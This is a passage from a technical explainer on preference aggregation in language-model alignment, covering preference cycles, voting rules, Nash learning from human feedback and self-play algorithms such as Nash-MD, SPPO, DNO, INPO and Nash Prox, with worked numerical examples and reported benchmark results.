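A cycle among a hundred responses may involve only bad ones. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle while a fourth beats each of them with 51 to 53% of the vote. A score that ranks the fourth response first is good enough for choosing an answer. Under their model, such an overall winner becomes rare as the number of responses, n, grows. Its probability falls roughly as 1/√n for three labelers, though this result, too, is about small panels.

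### How common cycles are

It is easier to find evidence that cycles occur than evidence of how often they occur. Pásztor and colleagues cite earlier work that observed them in the judgements of people and of language models used as judges, and Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 paper by Kurrild-Klitgaard for cycles in real-world data. Liu and colleagues also simulated populations by randomly drawing the share of people who held each of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of these populations had a cycle. Nothing suggests that real populations are spread evenly over all possible mixtures, so this figure may not match how often cycles occur in practice.

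Dong and colleagues fitted scores to people's ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot dialogues, and found some error that no score could remove. This is indirect evidence of cycles, because the error also comes from preferences that form a single order but don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula. It therefore overstates how much cycles matter.

Another approach is to build a model that can represent cycles and test whether it predicts better. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from a theorem that the log-odds of all pairwise preferences can be split uniquely into differences between scores and a purely cyclic part that averages to zero for every response.

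In the three-group example, the log-odds are 0.62 for A over B, 1.10 for B over C and 0.41 for C over A. The scores in the first part are 0.16 for B, 0.07 for A and −0.23 for C. The cyclic part adds 0.71 to each response's log-odds against the next one in the ring, so the log-odds for B over C are 0.39 + 0.71 = 1.10. The largest gap between scores is only 0.39, so most of this population's preferences are cyclic, and a reward model cannot represent that part.

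Huang and colleagues' model learns an ordinary score for each response, plus a list of numbers that produces the cyclic part of the preferences. On RewardBench 2, with a 2-billion-parameter base model, it improved on the standard reward model by about 1.2%. That benchmark is built mainly on verifiable answers, so it is unlikely to show a large gain even if cycles matter. The extra numbers may also have helped for reasons unrelated to cycles.

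Three-group cycles occur only when the groups rank several responses differently in a particular pattern. This seems more likely for advice, humour or politics than for arithmetic. Without measured rates of cycles for such prompts, the colour example is a safer argument against a single score, because it requires only that the majority's first choice be a minority's last.

### When one person labels each pair

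In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why RLHF succeeds even though it can ignore majorities. Companies usually have only one person label each pair of responses, because a second label for every pair would double the cost. They prove that if every pair has exactly one label, the fitted scores put a Condorcet winner first whenever there is one. If the labels form a complete ranking, the scores reproduce it.

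The proof relies on every recorded share of wins being either 0 or 1. A response's Borda total is then the number of rivals it beat, so no response can have a higher total than one that beat all its rivals. The colour example can't arise in such data, because each pair has only one label and every win counts the same. In that example, red came out ahead because its unanimous win over green counted for more than blue's narrow wins.

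But the "majority" in this theorem is the one person who labelled the pair. Suppose a different random member of the population labels each pair in the colour example. Blue, the favourite of the population's majority, wins both of its comparisons only 36% of the time, while red wins both of its own 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the labels form a cycle and all three scores are equal. In the three-group example, A and B each come top about 26% of the time and C 15%, and the scores are equal in the other 33%.

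For InstructGPT, a single labeler ranked all the responses to a prompt. The recorded ranking therefore has no cycles, but the reward model learns only one person's taste from it. In the three-group example, 40% of such labelers would rank A first, 35% would rank B first and 25% would rank C first.

The theorem also treats each prompt separately and lets its scores take any value, whereas a real reward model uses the same weights for all prompts. If a thousand similar prompts each have one label per pair, from a thousand different people, a network that doesn't overfit will learn the average choice instead of memorising each label, and those averages give the Borda ranking again. A simpler explanation of RLHF's success is that on many prompts people largely agree about which answer is better, so most reasonable voting rules would pick the same one.

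For datasets with several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues also propose replacing each pair's labels with a single label for the response the majority preferred, then training as usual. The resulting scores rank responses by the number of majorities they win, which is the *Copeland rule* in social choice theory. If every labeler ranks all the responses, this always puts a Condorcet winner first. In the colour example, blue wins two majorities, red one and green none, so blue gets the highest score.

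Developers would have to pay for many labels per pair, and a 51% majority would count as much as a unanimous one. The change doesn't resolve cycles either. In the three-group example, each response wins one majority vote, so all three get the same score. The optimal policy is then the reference policy.

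## Nash learning from human feedback, a policy that no rival beats

In the three-group example, every response loses a majority vote to another, but a policy can randomize among several responses. In Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues introduced, developers train a preference model instead of the reward model used in RLHF. They then look for the policy that does best against its strongest rival, rather than the one with the highest average score.

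### Training the preference model

Munos and colleagues build the preference model from a language model prompted to choose the better of two summaries. They apply the logistic function to the number the model computes for one chosen token, which gives a probability, and train the model by minimising −ln p(y_w ≻ y_l|x) over the labelled pairs. The reward model's loss has the same form, but its probability must come from the difference between two scores. The preference model has no such constraint, so it can learn probabilities of 0.65, 0.75 and 0.60 for the three pairs in the example.

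The theory assumes that p(y ≻ y'|x) and p(y' ≻ y|x) add up to 1. Probabilities computed from a separate score for each response always satisfy this condition, but those from a network that reads the two responses in order may not. If the preferred response always came first in training, the network could reach a loss of zero by always choosing the first response. Developers therefore have to build the condition into the network or train it on each pair in both orders.

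### The best worst case

For two policies, p(π ≻ π') is the probability that a random person prefers a response from π to one from π', averaged over the prompts. NLHF looks for the policy that achieves

max over π of min over π' of p(π ≻ π').

The inner minimum finds the rival that does best against π, and the outer maximum finds the policy that loses least to such a rival. For the running example, the results are:

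| Policy | Strongest rival | Win rate against that rival |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | C | 40% |
| Always B (the RLHF answer) | A | 35% |
| Always C | B | 25% |
| Each a third of the time | B | 47% |
| A 50%, B 20%, C 30% | none stands out | 50% |

To find the last row, write a, b and c for the shares of A, B and C. Against such a mixture, always answering A wins 0.15b − 0.10c more than half the time, because A beats B by 15 points more than an even split and loses to C by 10. For B the excess is 0.25c − 0.15a, and for C it is 0.10a − 0.25b. All three are zero when a, b and c are in the ratio 5 : 2 : 3. The win rates against the mixture are then:

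- always A: 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.50
- always B: 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.50
- always C: 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.50

Any other policy is a mixture of these three, so it also wins exactly half the time. In a three-way cycle, each response's share is proportional to the size of the majority between the other two. A gets the largest share because the vote between B and C is the most lopsided. B gets the smallest share even though it has the highest Borda score.

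### Why nobody can guarantee more than half

The objective describes a game in which one player picks π, the other picks π', and each tries to maximize the probability that its own responses are preferred. The game is symmetric, since both players choose from the same policies and p(π ≻ π') + p(π' ≻ π) = 1. A policy therefore wins exactly half the time against a copy of itself. The rival can always choose the same policy, so no policy can guarantee a win rate above 1/2.

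Some policy guarantees at least 1/2 against any rival. By von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, the best result a player can guarantee is the same whether it commits to its policy first or chooses after seeing the rival's. A player who chooses second can copy the rival's policy and so get at least 1/2. The value of the game is therefore 1/2. When both players use a policy that guarantees 1/2, neither gains by changing, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

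If randomly chosen people made blind comparisons between this policy's answers and those of any other model, the other model would win at most half of the comparisons on average. Social choice theorists call this kind of solution a maximal lottery.

### When the solution mixes

Liu and colleagues prove that, when no pair of responses is exactly tied, the NLHF solution without a KL penalty gives a single response if and only if there is a Condorcet winner, a response y that a majority prefers to every other response. If y is a Condorcet winner, always giving y wins more than half of the comparisons against any different policy, so it is the only solution. Conversely, if always giving y is a solution, no other response wins more than half the time against y. Since there are no ties, each wins less than half the time, so y is the Condorcet winner.

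In the colour example, where RLHF chose red, NLHF therefore always answers blue. Even when some responses form a cycle, the solution may not be a mixture, because another response may beat all of them. When the solution is a mixture, it uses at least three responses, because a mixture of two would lose to the one the majority prefers.

The mixture can also leave out responses in a cycle. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two thirds of people prefer response 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 1. Two thirds also prefer 3 to 1 and 2 to 4. The only solution gives responses 1, 2 and 3 a third of the time each and never gives 4, which would win only 44% of comparisons against that mixture.

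Liu and colleagues argue that NLHF will usually mix responses, because Condorcet winners are rare in their model when there are many responses. As with cycles, though, that result is about small panels of labelers. If no two weights are equal, the response with the largest weight is a Condorcet winner in the whole population that their Luce model describes, and NLHF would always give that response if it had the true preference function. Liu and colleagues also prove that RLHF and NLHF choose the same response whenever the Bradley–Terry model holds, there are no ties and the KL penalty is negligible. Any mixing in such a population would therefore come from the small panel and would not protect a lasting minority.

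### Adding the KL penalty

The version of NLHF that developers would train has a KL penalty for each player. The first player's payoff becomes

p(π ≻ π') − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π' ‖ π_ref).

A player now loses payoff by moving away from the reference policy and gains when its rival does so. As in RLHF, this penalty keeps the policy near responses on which the learned model is more likely to be accurate. The game remains symmetric, and its value is still 1/2.

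The penalty also guarantees a unique equilibrium. Without it, an equilibrium policy could split probability between two equally liked responses in any proportion. The penalty ensures that there is exactly one best reply to any policy. Suppose π₁ and π₂ are both equilibrium policies. Each gets at least 1/2 against the other, and the two payoffs add up to 1, so both are exactly 1/2. No policy can get more than 1/2 against π₂, so π₁ and π₂ are both best replies to π₂ and must be the same policy.

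The best reply has the same form as RLHF's exact solution, with a win rate in place of the score. At equilibrium the policy is the best reply to itself:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( p(y ≻ π*)/τ ) / Z.

Unlike the RLHF formula, this one has the unknown policy on both sides, so finding π* requires iteration. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so training can multiply the reference policy's odds between two responses by at most exp(1/τ). RLHF has no such limit because the gap between two scores can be arbitrarily large.

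If the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often, the equilibrium policy in the running example gives A about 44% of the time, B 32% and C 24% at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.01, the shares are about 51%, 21% and 28%. RLHF at τ = 0.1 gave A 33%, B 65% and C 2%. The values of τ are not strictly comparable between the two methods, because RLHF weighs its penalty against differences in score, while Nash learning uses differences in probability.

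### Nash-MD

The obvious way to train such a policy, improving it repeatedly against its current self, can produce a cycle. In the running example without a penalty, the best reply to always B is always A, the best reply to always A is always C, and the best reply to always C is always B. With smaller steps, the policy may still circle the equilibrium. In many such methods the average of all past policies approaches the equilibrium, but to use that average developers would have to store many copies of a large model. They therefore need last-iterate convergence, in which the current policy itself approaches the equilibrium.

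*Nash-MD*, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, achieves this by changing the opponent. MD stands for mirror descent, a family of methods that improve a distribution while penalising large moves from the last one. Each iteration has two steps, with a step size η. The first mixes the current policy π_t with the reference policy:

m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ),

where ∝ means that the probabilities still have to be divided by their sum. This is a *geometric mixture*, a weighted average of the logarithms of the two policies' probabilities. The second step raises the probability of responses that do well against the mixture:

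π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) · exp( η · p(y ≻ m_t) ).

The second step has the same form as RLHF's exact solution, with m_t as the reference policy, the win rate against m_t as the score, and 1/η as the penalty weight.

In the running example with τ = 0.1 and an even reference policy, the theorem below uses η = 2/(τ(t + 2)), which starts at 10 and falls at every iteration. At t = 0 the mixture is the reference policy, against which A, B and C win 51.7%, 53.3% and 45.0% of the time. The new policy gives them probabilities of 37%, 44% and 19%. B leads, as it does in RLHF, because it does best against an even mix. In the next iteration the opponent contains more B, which helps A, and the policy moves to 41%, 40% and 19%. Later iterations bring it to the equilibrium of 44%, 32% and 24%.

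Munos and colleagues prove that each iteration satisfies

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π* ‖ π_t) + 2η².

The first term shrinks the distance to the equilibrium. The proof uses the fact that no policy beats π*, so a step towards whatever wins against the mixture can't on balance lead away from π*. The last term is the error from taking a step of finite size, so η has to fall over time. With the step sizes above, the distance after T iterations is at most

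8 / (τ²(T + 1)).

The bound is very loose for small τ. After two iterations of the example, it allows a divergence of 267, while the actual value is about 0.02. The bound's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on the probability of the reference policy's least likely response. A similar method that plays against the current policy, without the mixture, also has last-iterate convergence, but its known convergence rate does depend on that probability, which is tiny for a language model.

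### The version for language models

Nash-MD as stated updates the probability of every possible response, which is impossible for a language model. The practical version uses a policy gradient. For each prompt, the current policy writes a response y and the opponent writes y'. The training program then changes the policy's weights along

( p(y ≻ y'|x) − 1/2 − τ · ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] ) · ∇ ln π(y|x).

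This is REINFORCE with the preference model's output as the reward. The baseline is 1/2, the win rate of any response against itself, so the method needs no critic. If people were available during training, their choices could replace the preference model's output, which would remove the model's errors.

The opponent is a geometric mixture of the policy and the reference policy, with a fixed weight β on the reference policy. Sampling whole responses from that mixture would require an infeasible sum over all possible responses, so the practical version mixes the two models one token at a time. If β = 0.5 and two possible tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 under the policy and 0.5 each under the reference policy, the opponent gives them probabilities of about 0.67 and 0.33. Mixing token by token produces a somewhat different distribution from mixing whole responses, and Munos and colleagues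 don't analyse the difference. The practical version also takes a single gradient step where the theory solves a whole maximisation, and keeps β fixed where the theory reduces the mixing weight, so the convergence theorem doesn't cover it.

With β = 0 the policy plays against itself, and with β = 1 it always plays against the fixed starting model. Munos and colleagues expect neither extreme to converge to the equilibrium in general. Later algorithms use other opponents. For example, in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), each policy competes against a population of opponents.

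### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tested the method on the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues used. They trained a preference model and a reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 comparisons. They then trained a smaller policy for 10,000 steps with each method, starting from the same fine-tuned model. PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger language model, compared the policies' summaries, with 2,000 samples for each pair of policies. The margin of error was at most 2.3 points.

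| Opponent in training | Preferred to RLHF | Preferred to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| The policy itself (β = 0) | 48.9% | 98.3% |
| β = 0.125 | 59.8% | 98.2% |
| β = 0.25 | 51.9% | 98.9% |
| β = 0.375 | 56.1% | 98.7% |
| β = 0.5 | 50.1% | 98.5% |
| β = 0.625 | 43.6% | 98.2% |
| β = 0.75 | 28.4% | 96.5% |
| The fixed starting model (β = 1) | 14.8% | 94.3% |

The policy trained with β = 0.125 also beat every other policy in the experiment. Its narrowest win was against the β = 0.375 policy, at 53%. A second family of opponents, built by averaging the policy's past weights, did worse against RLHF, with win rates between 32% and 51%.

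Munos and colleagues warn that these results do not show that either method is better. NLHF learned from a preference model and RLHF from a reward model, and any fair comparison would have to account for the quality of those models. They didn't tune the settings heavily, and they call for a larger evaluation. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* repeats the win rate of 0.598, which is now used to summarize the whole experiment.

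That number is also the best result from a dozen NLHF variants compared with one RLHF policy, although the team did choose that policy's KL weight from five candidates. The win rates for neighbouring values of β (59.8%, 51.9% and 56.1%) fall and then rise by more than judging error would explain. Chance differences between training runs could account for much of the lead over RLHF.

The poor result at β = 1 needs another explanation. That policy was trained only to beat the starting model, yet it did so less often than any other. By the training preference model, with the KL penalty included, it scored 93.3% against the starting model, compared with 98.6% for β = 0.125. Training was supposed to maximise this score, so it had not reached its optimum. Munos and colleagues suggest that the policy overfitted the preference model, but overfitting would better explain a low score from PaLM 2 than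 a low score from the preference model itself. A weak opponent may provide little training signal once the policy wins nearly every comparison.

The gap between the two judges is larger for self-play, which scored 74.1% against RLHF under the training preference model and 48.9% under PaLM 2. For β = 0.125, the score fell from 76.9% to 59.8%. Some of the difference between judges may come from overoptimisation of the preference model, but the training scores also include the KL terms, so they are not plain win rates.

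### Does a preference model help?

Munos and colleagues offer three reasons to prefer NLHF: a preference model can express more, it depends less on which responses the data contains, and the equilibrium better reflects a diverse population.

Preference models are provably more expressive than reward models, but on the summaries the preference model was only slightly more accurate, at about 78% on test comparisons against 76% for the reward model. Preferences between summaries may rarely form cycles, and even this small gain may come from the preference model reading both texts together.

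With unlimited comparisons, a preference model learns the true probability for each pair, regardless of which pairs are common. Bradley–Terry scores can depend on which pairs are common, as they do in the running example. Munos and colleagues prove that whenever the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit perfectly, some other mix of the same responses would give different scores. They conclude that developers who collect data in several rounds could keep adding to one preference model, but would have to retrain a reward model completely.

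A preference model learned from limited data still depends on that data, and the equilibrium can be very sensitive to the model's errors. Suppose the data contains no comparisons between answers A and C, and the model predicts that 60% of people prefer A when in fact 60% prefer C. A then appears to be a Condorcet winner, and NLHF always answers A. If the model instead predicts that 90% prefer C, NLHF answers A 31% of the time, B 50% and C 19%. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that most analyses of Nash methods study how fast an algorithm solves a fixed and known preference game, which leaves out errors in the game itself.

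### Does mixing serve a diverse population?

To show how the equilibrium reflects diverse preferences, Munos and colleagues imagine three groups of nearly equal size. One group prefers response 2 to response 1, another prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. Each is indifferent about the other pairs. RLHF always gives response 1 if the group that prefers 2 to 1 is slightly smaller than the others, and always gives response 2 if that group is slightly larger. NLHF gives each response about a third of the time in both cases, so a tiny change in the population hardly affects it.

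This stability depends on the cycle. With only two responses and no KL penalty, NLHF always gives the one that 51% prefer, and switches completely to the other if that support falls to 49%. In the colour example, it also gives nothing to the 40% of the group who like blue least.

Even when the policy mixes, users may not want a random answer. Someone who asks twice whether a medicine is safe with alcohol shouldn't get a different answer the second time just because the population is divided. The guarantee that no rival beats the policy also holds only on average over the policy's random choices. In the running example, once the policy has answered A, 60% of people would have preferred C. Randomness is easier to defend when someone asks for a poem or a name for a cat. Liu and colleagues argue for varied answers mainly on prompts that ask for opinions, where a single answer could suppress minority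 views.

Mixing also doesn't match answers to the people who want them. In the running example, 35% of people rank B first, but NLHF gives B only 20% of the time, and it gives B to everyone equally often. If the prompts don't reveal who belongs to which group, the outcomes are:

| Policy | People get their first choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLHF: A 50%, B 20%, C 30% | 34.5% | 31.0% | 34.5% |
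| RLHF: always B | 35% | 40% | 25% |
| Always A | 40% | 25% | 35% |

RLHF's answer, which loses to A by 65 to 35 in a direct vote, leaves the fewest people with their last choice. No rival beats NLHF's policy, but it does slightly worse than RLHF on first choices and much worse on last choices. Whether that matters depends on how strongly people feel about their choices. A model that knew each user's group could give everyone their first choice. When the prompt contains that information, both methods can use it, because scores and preference functions both depend on the prompt, x. When it doesn't, asking the user a follow-up question could do more for diversity than a random draw.

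## Self-play algorithms for the Nash objective and their results

In self-play, a policy repeatedly improves against its current self. If the game is cyclic, the policy may never reach the Nash equilibrium. The algorithms developed since Nash-MD differ mainly in how they prevent this.

### Why self-play can circle

In rock–paper–scissors, the equilibrium policy plays each option a third of the time. Leave out the KL penalty for now and consider the update

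π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp( η · p(y ≻ π_t) ),

which favours whatever wins against the current policy. A tie counts as half a win. With a step size of η = 4 and a policy that starts out playing rock half the time, the update gives:

| Step | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 24.9% | 64.6% | 10.5% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 42.9% | 55.3% |
| 6 | 6.8% | 1.6% | 91.6% |
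| 8 | 78.4% | 0.1% | 21.5% |

The policy moves from rock to paper, then to scissors and back to rock, and ends up further from the equilibrium than it started. Smaller steps slow this drift but don't stop it. In this game, each step increases KL(π* ‖ π_t) by ln Z_t, where Z_t is the average of exp(η · (p(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2)) over responses y drawn from π_t. The exponent averages zero because a policy's win rate against itself is 1/2. By Jensen's inequality, Z_t is therefore at least 1, so the divergence never falls.

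The average of the first eight policies is much harder to beat than the policy at step 8. The average plays rock 22% of the time, paper 32% and scissors 46%, and the best rival wins 57% of games against it. Always playing paper wins 78% of games against the policy at step 8.

### From IPO to self-play

*Identity preference optimisation* (IPO) has no such cycles because its opponent never changes. As Huang and colleagues restate it, IPO maximises

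p(π ≻ μ) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

for a fixed policy μ. The exact solution is the best reply to μ, which generally isn't the Nash equilibrium. In the three-group example, if μ gives A, B and C equally often, B has the highest win rate, so IPO favours B just as RLHF does.

IPO trains on pairs. For a winner y and a loser y', let

h = ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − ln[π(y')/π_ref(y')].

The loss is (h − 1/(2τ))². If y wins every comparison, this loss is lowest at a finite h, which is 5 when τ = 0.1, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as h grows. If y wins only 65% of the time, the target for h is 5 when y wins and −5 when it loses, so the average loss is lowest at h = 1.5.

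Online IPO draws both responses from the current policy, so the policy is its own opponent. The average target for a pair (y, y') is (p(y ≻ y') − 1/2)/τ, which becomes (p(y ≻ π) − 1/2)/τ when averaged over y' drawn from the policy. The best fit therefore sets ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] equal to p(y ≻ π)/τ plus a constant, which is the equation for the regularised Nash equilibrium.

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, show that each online IPO update is, up to scaling and clipping, a REINFORCE step in which the two responses serve as each other's baseline. They prove that the current policy converges if τ is large enough relative to how sharply the policy changes with its weights. They also assume that the policy has no bad local optima of a certain kind, which holds when the policy is a simple table of probabilities but not for neural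 networks in general. It is unclear whether τ has to be large, but in their small experiments the distance to equilibrium rose and fell during training when τ was small.

### Averaging over past play

Self-play preference optimisation for general reinforcement learning (SPO), its language-model counterpart SPPO, and direct Nash optimisation (DNO) rely on the average of all past policies. SPO rewards each response with its win rate against other samples from the same policy. SPPO estimates the same win rate from K samples and fits the update above by minimising

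( ln[π(y)/π_t(y)] − η · (p̂(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2) )²

over responses y from π_t, where p̂ is the estimate.

The average works because a response that keeps winning also keeps becoming more likely, and its probability can't exceed 1. Add up the logarithms of the updates over T steps, starting from π_1. The total amount by which y's win rates exceed 1/2 is at most

ln(1/π_1(y))/η + T · η/8,

since ln Z_t is never more than η²/8. Dividing by T and choosing the best step size shows that y beats the average policy at most

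1/2 + √( ln(1/π_1(y)) / (2T) )

of the time. With three options and an even start, no rival wins more than 52.3% after 1,000 steps. After three steps the bound is 93%, which guarantees almost nothing, and three rounds is a common length for these experiments. The bound is also weaker for responses that the starting model rarely gives, which includes almost every long text.

DNO has the same guarantee for exact updates, but the version developers can run is quite different. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) reimplemented it in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. In each round, the current policy writes five responses to each prompt, and a stronger teacher model adds one. An annotator model rates all six from 0 to 6. The program pairs responses rated at least 5 with ones rated clearly lower, adds some pairs from earlier rounds, and trains with the DPO loss, using the current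 policy as the reference.

This is DPO repeated on fresh data. The DPO loss treats the preferred response as almost certain to win, whereas the target probability in the exact DNO update is at most σ(1), about 0.73, because two win rates can't differ by more than 1. Rescaling and large rating gaps are meant to compensate for this difference, but Tsai and colleagues didn't test whether they do. They also evaluated the last policy of each run rather than the average policy, which the theorem covers.

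### A stable update written as a loss on pairs

Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO) keeps the pull towards the reference policy. Its exact update is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ) · exp( η · p(y ≻ π_t) ),

which differs from Nash-MD only in playing against π_t instead of the geometric mixture. With ητ = 1, the old policy drops out and the update jumps straight to the best reply. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, who adapted INPO to image generators, warn that such jumps can be unstable. In rock–paper–scissors with τ = 0.1 and an even reference policy, a policy near the equilibrium spirals inwards if η is below about 2.1. With larger steps, including the best reply at η = 10, it spirals outwards.

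As in DPO, the unknown normalising constant cancels when the logarithms for two responses are subtracted. What remains on the left is

h_t = ln[π(y)/π(y')] − ητ · ln[π_ref(y)/π_ref(y')] − (1 − ητ) · ln[π_t(y)/π_t(y')],

and it should equal η times the difference between the two responses' win rates against π_t. Estimating those win rates would take many comparisons. INPO instead draws both responses from π_t, asks for one verdict, and minimises (h_t − η/2)² with the winner as y. The averaging argument for online IPO shows that the minimum is the same. Hu and colleagues replace the square with a logistic loss, which pushes in the right direction but no longer has exactly this minimum.

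Self-play updates are guaranteed to approach the regularised equilibrium if the step sizes are suitable, training solves each round exactly, and the policy's own samples provide enough information about the game.

### Extra and proximal steps

Extragradient preference optimisation (EGPO) takes a trial step first, measures which responses win against the trial policy, and then takes the real step from the original position. Take the rock–paper–scissors policy at step 2, which plays paper 64.6% of the time. An ordinary update would raise this to 73%. If the update uses that result only as a trial, scissors looks much better, and the real step leads to 9% rock, 51% paper and 40% scissors. The divergence from the equilibrium falls from 0.26 to 0.24, whereas the ordinary update would raise it to 0.43. (For simplicity, the example leaves out EGPO's KL penalty.)

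*Optimistic multiplicative weights* saves the extra round of comparisons by using the win rates from the previous step as a forecast. In Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, the two steps are

π_t(y) ∝ π̂_t(y) · exp( η · p(y ≻ π_{t−1}) )

π̂_{t+1}(y) ∝ π̂_t(y) · exp( η · p(y ≻ π_t) ).

The first line computes the forecast, and the second corrects it from the same starting point. Neither uses the reference policy, so the method is designed to find the equilibrium of the original game. For rock–paper–scissors, the theorem requires η < 1.

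Chen and colleagues compare how many steps the methods need to bring a policy's gap from equilibrium below δ. SPPO needs about 1/δ² steps and EGPO about 1/δ. After an initial phase that can be long, optimistic multiplicative weights needs only a fixed number of additional steps each time the gap is halved. The guarantees for EGPO and optimistic multiplicative weights apply to the current policy, while SPPO's applies to the average policy.

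The fast rate requires an equilibrium that gives every possible response some probability. This assumption is reasonable for rock–paper–scissors but not for text. If one answer is a copy of another with an obvious error added, and does worse against every rival, every equilibrium gives it zero probability. Even when the condition holds, the bound on the initial phase can grow as the sixth power of 1/ε, where ε is the equilibrium's smallest probability and would be extremely small for a language model.

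*Nash Prox*, from Tiapkin and colleagues, adds a second KL penalty towards a recent copy of the policy, with weight τ'. The stronger penalty makes each intermediate game easier to solve. After solving it, the method updates the copy and starts again, so the second penalty slows movement without changing the final equilibrium. With η = 1/(τ + τ'), each round solves

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ) · exp( η · p(y ≻ π_{t+1}) ).

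This is INPO's update with the new policy as the opponent. Because that policy appears on both sides of the update equation, each round needs many gradient steps with fresh samples. In practice, the opponent is a copy of the policy whose weights are a moving average of the policy's weights.

If every round is solved exactly, KL(π* ‖ π_t) shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + τ/(2τ') per round. With τ' = 10τ, as in one of the team's experiments, about 14 rounds are enough to halve the divergence. This guarantee doesn't require a large τ, but the version with gradient steps still needs the other assumptions about the policy's shape.

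### Main results

Most of the experiments use AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts on which a judge model compares the trained model's answers with another model's. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. In the table, the DNO results come from Tsai and colleagues, the INPO and DENPO results from *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, the SPPO and DSPPO results from Huang and colleagues, and the Nash Prox result from Tiapkin and colleagues.

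| Method | Starting model | Feedback in training | Test judge | Win rate, before → after | Other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNO | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GPT-4o ratings | GPT-4o | 31.7% → 45.3% | Offline DPO: 37.0% |
| DNO | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | GPT-4o ratings | GPT-4o | 6.8% → 18.4% | Offline DPO: 7.1% |
| INPO | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Reward model | GPT-4 Turbo | 28.6% → 45.8% | XPO: 40.8% |
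| DENPO | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Reward model | GPT-4 Turbo | 28.6% → 47.9% | XPO: 40.8% |
| SPPO | Gemma 2 9B Instruct | Bradley–Terry model | GPT-4o mini | 38.4% → 48.8% | – |
| DSPPO | Gemma 2 9B Instruct | Model with a cyclic part | GPT-4o mini | 38.4% → 52.2% | – |
| Nash Prox | Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned | Pairwise judge | Gemma 3 27B | 50% → 94.3% | Online DPO: 93.3% |

The last row uses held-out prompts and gives win rates against the starting model, so its "before" value is 50% by definition. The other rows use different judges and opponents, so they can't be ranked against each other. XPO is online DPO with an added incentive to explore. DENPO is a variant of INPO discussed below, and DSPPO is SPPO with feedback that changes during training.

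### What causes the gains

The gains from DNO, INPO, DENPO and SPPO in these experiments can't come from handling cyclic preferences, because the feedback contained none. GPT-4o's ratings put the six candidates for each prompt in a single order, as a reward model's scores do. Tsai and colleagues note that they did not test cyclic preferences.

Huang and colleagues come closest to such a test. Their preference model has a part that can represent cycles, and the 9-billion-parameter policy trained with it scored 3.4 points higher than the one trained with a Bradley–Terry model. But the comparison also switched the algorithm from SPPO to DSPPO, which first emphasises the scores and gradually brings in the cyclic part. In a separate experiment that used the same preference model throughout, this switch raised the score by 1.75 points. Their preference model was also slightly more accurate than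 the Bradley–Terry model on RewardBench 2, so better judgement on ordinary pairs may explain part of the remaining gain.

Fresh samples are another likely cause. Offline DPO used a fixed set of answers from other models, while DNO used answers from the current policy. One round of DNO already beat three passes of offline DPO, 39.0% to 37.0%. Tsai and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the advantage of online training mainly to sampling from the current policy.

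The advantage of the Nash methods nearly disappears when every method is run with fresh samples and the same judge. Tiapkin and colleagues tested the methods this way, and Nash Prox won 53.4% of direct comparisons with online DPO, which has no equilibrium objective. Online DPO won 52.8% against online IPO, a Nash method. The margins of error are 1.7 points. Nash Prox also beat online IPO 56.3% of the time, and since the two differ mainly in the extra penalty, the gain seems to come from more stable training.

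The same team found a much clearer difference on an artificial game with built-in cycles. Nash Prox got closest to the equilibrium, averaged over 25 runs, and online DPO diverged. Nash methods therefore solve the problem they were designed for, but the chat results don't show that this problem arises often enough with ordinary prompts to matter.

The teacher's answers also matter a great deal. In a separate set of DNO runs, Tsai and colleagues removed one component at a time:

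| DNO variant | Length-controlled win rate | Uncorrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 43.9% | 41.8% |
| No teacher answers | 37.0% | 40.9% |
| Teacher's answer always preferred | 35.2% | 42.0% |
| Only pairs won by the teacher's answer | 38.0% | 38.6% |
| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% |

Without teacher answers, DNO scored about the same as offline DPO, though the two runs had different data and training budgets. The last variant also started from a different model, and it scored 9.9 points lower than a full run from that model. Most variants have nearly the same win rate before the correction for length, so much of the apparent benefit depends on that correction. The full method's answers were the longest in this set, at 5,324 characters on average, and nobody has checked the correction for answers that long.

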